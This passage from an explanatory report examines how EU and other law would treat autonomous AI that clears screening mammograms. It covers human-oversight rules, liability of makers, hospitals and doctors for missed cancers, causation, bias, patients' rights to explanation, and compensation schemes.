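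Even in 2028, the Act will generally cover systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Vara changed its AI models three times during PRAIM, so the exemption might not last long.

Parts of Article 14 support Vara's position. The people overseeing a system must be able to monitor it, notice anomalies and stop it, and the safeguards should suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article requires two people to confirm each result only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Lawmakers could have required confirmation of each medical result but did not.

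However, overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation". Someone who sees only a site's monthly rates cannot reverse a wrong all-clear, because she doesn't know which woman received it. Vara could reply that a radiographer who notices a lump can send that woman's images to a radiologist. That would let the radiographer override the software, provided she knows she can and the software holds its result until she has had the chance to do so.

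Article 14 requires oversight by people, and ATMON is also software, so a programme would need to name someone who receives the alerts, understands them and has the authority to stop automatic clearing. This could plausibly satisfy the article, though no court has ruled on it. The oversight would be hard to call effective for missed cancers, because a single site could go years without noticing that they had doubled. A regulator could reasonably insist on pooled data and registry checks before accepting the arrangement.

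### A missed cancer and four possible defendants

Suppose an EU country changes its guidelines to let software clear mammograms that no radiologist has seen. The software clears a woman's mammogram, and eleven months later she finds a lump. The cancer has reached her lymph nodes, and she needs chemotherapy that earlier treatment might have spared her.

An injured patient could claim that someone was negligent or that the software was defective. A negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the patient a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused the patient a loss (Ungureanu, Matei and Malita, 2025, *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*). A defect claim depends on the product's safety rather than on anyone's carelessness.

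| Defendant | What she would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The software was less safe than people are entitled to expect | All such software misses some cancers |
| Hospital | Staff chose, installed or monitored it carelessly | A careful hospital will also have misses |
| Screening programme | Its rules or cut-off were unreasonable | Courts often give public bodies latitude on policy |
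| Supervising doctor | She neglected a task that was hers | She never saw the image |

A new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software supplied on its own. If the hospital installed the program in October 2026, the woman might first have to show that the 1985 directive covers it before she could hold the maker liable. A later update could bring the program under the new directive if it changed the program substantially.

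The patient would then have to prove that the software was defective. If the maker had disclosed how often the software misses cancer and regulators had accepted that rate, one missed cancer would not prove that the software was unsafe.

Her case would be stronger if the operating point was wrong after a machine upgrade, or if the version that read her scan missed more cancers than other versions did. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held that a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator from a batch with an abnormally high risk of failure could count as defective without proof that that particular device had failed. A woman cleared by a version known to be faulty could make a similar argument.

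She might also run her mammogram through other programs, as Ungureanu and colleagues suggest doing to establish a standard. A flag from one of them is weaker evidence than it looks, because if five programs each flag 10% of healthy mammograms and their false alarms are unrelated, at least one will flag a given healthy image 41% of the time. A fair test would fix the programs and cut-offs in advance and mix her image with many others.

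Ungureanu and colleagues suggest that a consistent record of correct diagnoses could make an expert witness unnecessary. That would be a poor rule for screening, where almost all negative results are correct and the dispute is about one of the few that are wrong.

A hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, but software is not an employee and cannot be negligent. The woman would therefore have to show that a person was careless, such as a manager who ignored an alarm or a technician who entered the wrong cut-off. If the hospital departed from professional guidance on monitoring, that could help her show carelessness.

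*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) describes how a court could hold that a hospital keeps its duty to provide safe care whatever tools it uses. That would make it easier to identify a defendant, but the judge would still have to decide what safe care means when every method of reading scans misses some tumours.

In an English case from 1999, three women in Kent had developed cervical cancer after laboratory screeners reported their smears as negative. The screeners could clear only normal slides and had to pass doubtful ones to someone senior, much as triage software does. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence because the slides showed abnormalities that a competent screener should not have cleared. A judge could similarly ask whether a mammogram that software had cleared was clearly normal. If it was not, the judge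 would face the harder question of whether to hold the software to the standard of a competent radiologist.

The screening programme decided that the benefits of automatic clearing justified missing some extra cancers. A court is unlikely to call this negligent if the programme had good evidence and recorded its reasons. The programme would be more exposed to liability if it raised the cut-off to save money without counting the additional cancers it would miss, or kept clearing women after learning of a fault.

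A doctor who oversees the system might be held responsible for ignoring an alarm or approving a site without testing the system there, but it is hard to see how she could be held responsible for one image among thousands that nobody asked her to read.

### Proving that the miss mattered

The woman must also show that a radiologist would have found the tumour. At the example site with 20,000 examinations a year, radiologists would have found the tumour in only about two of the roughly 11 cleared women who had a cancer before their next screening. Most claims would therefore fail if they relied on statistics alone. Experts would have to examine her old mammogram, preferably without knowing where the tumour later appeared.

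She must then show that the delay harmed her. Suppose that 20 in 100 women die within ten years of a late diagnosis, compared with 10 in 100 after an early one. If a woman dies within ten years of a late diagnosis, there is a 50% chance that she would have died anyway. A court that requires proof that the delay more likely than not caused her death would reject the claim, even though late diagnosis doubled the risk.

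English law has applied this standard strictly. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had wrongly thought a lump was harmless, and the delay reduced the patient's estimated chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords refused compensation for the lost chance. France and some American states do compensate people for such losses. In any country, the woman could claim more easily for the chemotherapy than for a lost chance of survival, provided experts agree that she would not have needed it eleven months earlier.

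The maker and the hospital hold most of the evidence about the software. Ungureanu and colleagues warn that trade secrets may keep technical evidence out of court and that judges may not understand the evidence they do receive. Under the new directive, a claimant who shows that her claim is plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely.

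These rules cover product claims but not negligence claims against hospitals. The European Commission proposed similar help for negligence claims in its draft AI Liability Directive of 2022 but later withdrew it. The woman may therefore have better access to the maker's evidence than to the hospital's, depending on national law.

Some of the evidence might no longer exist. The AI Act will require makers and users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. This woman found her lump after eleven months, so a hospital that deleted its logs at six months would have no record of the software version, the score or the operating point. For screening, a suitable period would have to cover at least the interval between invitations and the time allowed for bringing a claim.

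American courts give claimants wide access to documents, but whether a claimant can sue a device's maker can depend on how the FDA authorised the device. In 2008, the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Makers of devices that the FDA clears because they resemble earlier ones generally do not have this protection. The FDA clears most imaging software this way, so its makers are more exposed to lawsuits.

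### What the maker of IDx-DR has accepted

The company behind IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, has long argued that the maker should be accountable for an autonomous system. Lecture slides posted by CalTRC (2024), a Californian telehealth centre, summarise the position by stating that with assistive AI the clinician makes the medical decision and is liable, while with autonomous AI the computer makes the decision and its creator is liable. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology reports that the company bought liability insurance to cover injuries to patients.

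The position also has support from doctors. American Medical Association policy holds that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and should accept it. Digital Diagnostics' *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations* welcomed the association's approach. The company also benefits, since a primary care doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph is more likely to buy a device if she will not be liable for its diagnosis.

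The exact terms of the company's promise to accept liability do not appear to be public. In its pivotal trial, IDx-DR performed as expected and still missed about one in eight people with the disease. The promise might mean that the company pays each such patient who loses sight, or only that the company will be the defendant, in which case the patient would still have to prove a defect.

A doctor buying the device should check whether the promise covers her legal costs, whether the company caps its payments, and whether a poor photograph or an old software version cancels the cover. The promise would probably not cover her own mistakes, such as failing to pass on a referral.

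### Blame without control

Physicians still bear most of the blame for errors involving assistive software. According to AJMC (2026), US malpractice law holds them accountable whether or not they used AI. In a survey cited in the American College of Radiology's *Who Is Responsible and Liable*, 66.0% of the public and 57.3% of physicians thought the physician should be responsible for an AI error, while 32.9% and 43.8%, respectively, thought the vendor should be.

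A doctor who disagrees with the software may be particularly exposed to liability. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in a hypothetical case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. About three quarters sided with the patient when AI had found the abnormality, compared with between half and two thirds when AI had missed it too.

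The participants each read a short description, whereas a jury would hear witnesses and debate the case. Their reaction is partly reasonable, because a correct AI warning is evidence that the abnormality was visible. But it doesn't account for the false alarms that a radiologist is right to reject. Telling participants how often the AI's warnings were false made them less likely to blame a radiologist who had rejected one, at least for the brain bleed. A defendant's lawyer should therefore make sure the jury hears those figures.

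Fear of such verdicts could push doctors to follow the software. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology notes that once a device becomes the standard of care, a doctor who ignores its advice may be liable, while one who follows wrong advice may not be. In screening, a radiologist worried about lawsuits would recall almost every woman the software flags.

The gap between responsibility and control is widest when a hospital asks a doctor to approve software decisions in bulk. At the example site, she would sign for more than 11,000 cleared mammograms a year. If she had no time to look at the images, she could not have caught any of the misses, but her name would still be on the report. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they barely control.

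LaRocco and colleagues see the same danger in autonomous prescribing, and the prescribers they surveyed blamed organisations more than individuals. A nominal reviewer would be especially vulnerable under British radiation law. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, whoever signs for a task takes responsibility for it and remains responsible even if she delegates it. She can defend herself by showing that she took all reasonable steps to comply, but that would be difficult if she never opened the images.

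A fairer rule would hold a doctor responsible only for what she had the time, information and authority to change. If a hospital writes a contract that gives her nine seconds per case, the hospital should be responsible for what anyone would miss in that time. The hospital would then have to either pay for a real review or admit that the software decides alone.

### Bias inherited from past care

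A model trained on old records can repeat the unequal care they document. The doctors who provided that care are unlikely to be liable to a patient treated years later by a model they knew nothing about. The maker chose the records and what the model should predict, so it is the natural party to hold responsible for the result. A hospital may share responsibility if it did not check how the model performs on its own patients.

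The new directive allows a maker to argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the bias when it released the software, unless a country has removed this defence. The argument is unconvincing for gaps between ethnic groups, because researchers had found them by 2021 in cost-based patient selection and in chest X-ray models. A maker that did not look for such gaps would struggle to argue that they were undiscoverable.

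A patient harmed by bias could struggle to prove that bias caused the harm. Suppose software misses 15% of cancers in one ethnic group and 10% in everyone else. Only a third of the misses in that group are due to the higher miss rate, so if the software missed a patient's cancer, the odds are two to one that it would have missed it anyway. Discrimination law may suit the problem better than a personal injury claim, because it can compare groups. EU law forbids indirect racial discrimination in healthcare, and a claimant does not need to prove intent.

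Article 10 of the AI Act will require makers to document where their training data came from and why it was originally collected. They will also have to examine the data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. For a mammography program, useful records would include the hospitals and machine types, the number of women in each ethnic group, how long the women were followed up for later cancers, and which women were excluded.

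The FDA's guidance gives the example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The software was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but its labelling does not describe the mix of sites, breast density or ethnicity. The FDA treats it as a device, partly because a clinician without that information cannot judge whether the results apply to her patients. An autonomous system has no clinician to make that judgement at the time of use, so the screening programme would have to make it before switching the software on.

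Testing for bias requires sensitive data. The cost-based American software did not use race as an input, and the researchers found its bias only because they knew the patients' race. EU data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity and health. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the amended AI Act allows developers to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. Developers must show that they need the data, replace names with codes and delete the data afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this wider permission among the changes already in force.

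Using race to make the medical decision itself is harder to defend. Until 2021, a common American formula estimated higher kidney function for Black patients than for other patients with the same blood test result, which could delay referral or a transplant. A federal rule adopted in 2024 required hospitals, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Removing race from a formula would not always make it fairer, because the remaining inputs might predict disease less well for some groups. A maker that keeps race in its formula should have to show that patients in each group do better as a result.

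### The right to know and to ask for a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. European data protection authorities give access to health services as an example of a significant effect. An all-clear at screening ends a woman's tests until her next invitation, so there is a good argument that its effect is significant.

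When such a decision is based on health data, it generally requires either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A country could therefore pass a law allowing automatic clearing, with safeguards, or the programme could ask each woman for consent. If the programme asks, someone must read the mammograms of the women who decline. PRAIM's waiver of individual consent would be a weak precedent for automatic clearing, because radiologists read every image in PRAIM.

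A hospital may not be able to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a doctor sign off on the system's result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a recall score could count as the decision if doctors nearly always follow it without considering anything else.

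The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA controlled its own data, whereas a mammography company might process images only on a hospital's behalf. In that case the hospital would probably carry the main duties. A radiologist who examined the images and often disagreed with the score would also be making her own decision.

People subject to such a decision can ask how it was made. In 2025, the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company had to explain in understandable terms how it had used her data, and that giving her a formula was not enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

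The ruling helps less with images. A credit company can tell an applicant that a higher income would have changed the result, but a similar statement about the pixels of a mammogram would mean little to a patient. She would gain more from knowing that no radiologist had read the image, how often the software misses cancer and how to request a human reading. The AI Act's separate right to an explanation covers the stand-alone systems listed in the Act, but generally not AI in medical devices.

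A human reading is useful to a woman cleared by the software only if she can request it in time. If one cleared woman in 20 at the example site asked for one, the readings would take two radiologists about 12 hours a year in total. The programme could offer a human reading in the invitation and repeat the offer in the result letter, which should also say that a new lump needs attention whatever the software found.

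Patients in poorer countries may have none of these rights in practice. Brown and Yamoah report that no African country had implemented formal AI regulation by 2024. They propose that programmes tell patients when software is making the decision, explain it in a way that suits local language and literacy, and give them a way to reach a human. A clinic with no radiologist can't offer an immediate second reading, but it could give a patient with a persistent cough a sputum test whatever the software's result.

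### What different liability rules encourage

Under fault-based liability, a maker or hospital pays only if it was careless. This encourages it to follow professional guidance and keep good records, but gives it less reason to reduce the misses that happen despite reasonable care.

Strict liability would make the maker pay for certain harms whether or not it was careless. The EU's product liability rules, often called strict, still apply only when the product is defective. A stricter version would cover every cancer that the software missed and a radiologist would have found.

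The size of the payment would then influence the operating point. The Norwegian study by Bergan and colleagues reports how many examinations are cleared for each additional cancer missed. Assuming that each human reading costs €10 and each examination would otherwise have two, clearing an examination would save €20.

| Change in the scores cleared | Examinations cleared per additional cancer missed | Reading cost saved per additional cancer missed |
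|---|---|---|
| None to 1–5 | 3,674 | about €73,000 |
| 1–5 to 1–7 | 2,550 | about €51,000 |
| 1–7 to 1–8 | 405 | about €8,000 |

An organisation that kept the savings and paid €30,000 for each additional missed cancer would clear scores up to 7. At €5,000 it would clear scores up to 8, and at €60,000 only up to 5. If a fault rule accepted all these cut-offs as reasonable, the organisation would pay nothing and have a financial reason to choose the highest cut-off.

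This works only if the organisation that sets the cut-off also pays for the misses. If the maker pays while the hospital sets the cut-off and keeps the savings, the hospital has a financial incentive to clear more women. Applying strict liability only to software could also discourage the use of a program that is safer than people, because a hospital would pay for all the software's avoidable misses but only for its radiologists' careless ones. Prunoiu, Juverdeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, warn that heavier liability may slow the development and use of medical AI.

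Iong proposes keeping doctors responsible for decisions they make with assistive AI and moving liability towards organisations, backed by insurance, as the AI becomes more autonomous. This approach matches responsibility to control better than making the software a legal person, which no country has fully adopted. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* calls for a national deliberation on liability in Britain.

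No-fault compensation would pay injured patients from a fund. Sweden already has patient insurance that can cover a delayed diagnosis if an experienced specialist would have avoided the delay, and the patient does not have to prove negligence. With a similar fund for cleared mammograms, the woman in the example would not have to choose among four defendants. Staff might also report mistakes more readily if doing so did not amount to admitting fault.

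A levy on each cleared mammogram could fund compensation for missed cancers. At PRAIM's miss rate of 1.7 per 10,000 and €30,000 per case, the levy would be about €5, well below the €20 saved by omitting two readings. But if every maker paid the same levy, none would gain by missing fewer cancers. Charging each maker according to its miss rate would restore that incentive, but measuring those rates would require registry data from many sites.

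The fund would still need a rule about who qualifies. Compensating every cleared woman who had a cancer before her next screening would raise the levy to about €29, more than automatic clearing saves. It would also pay women whose tumours no radiologist could have seen, but not women with the same kind of tumour whose images a human had read.
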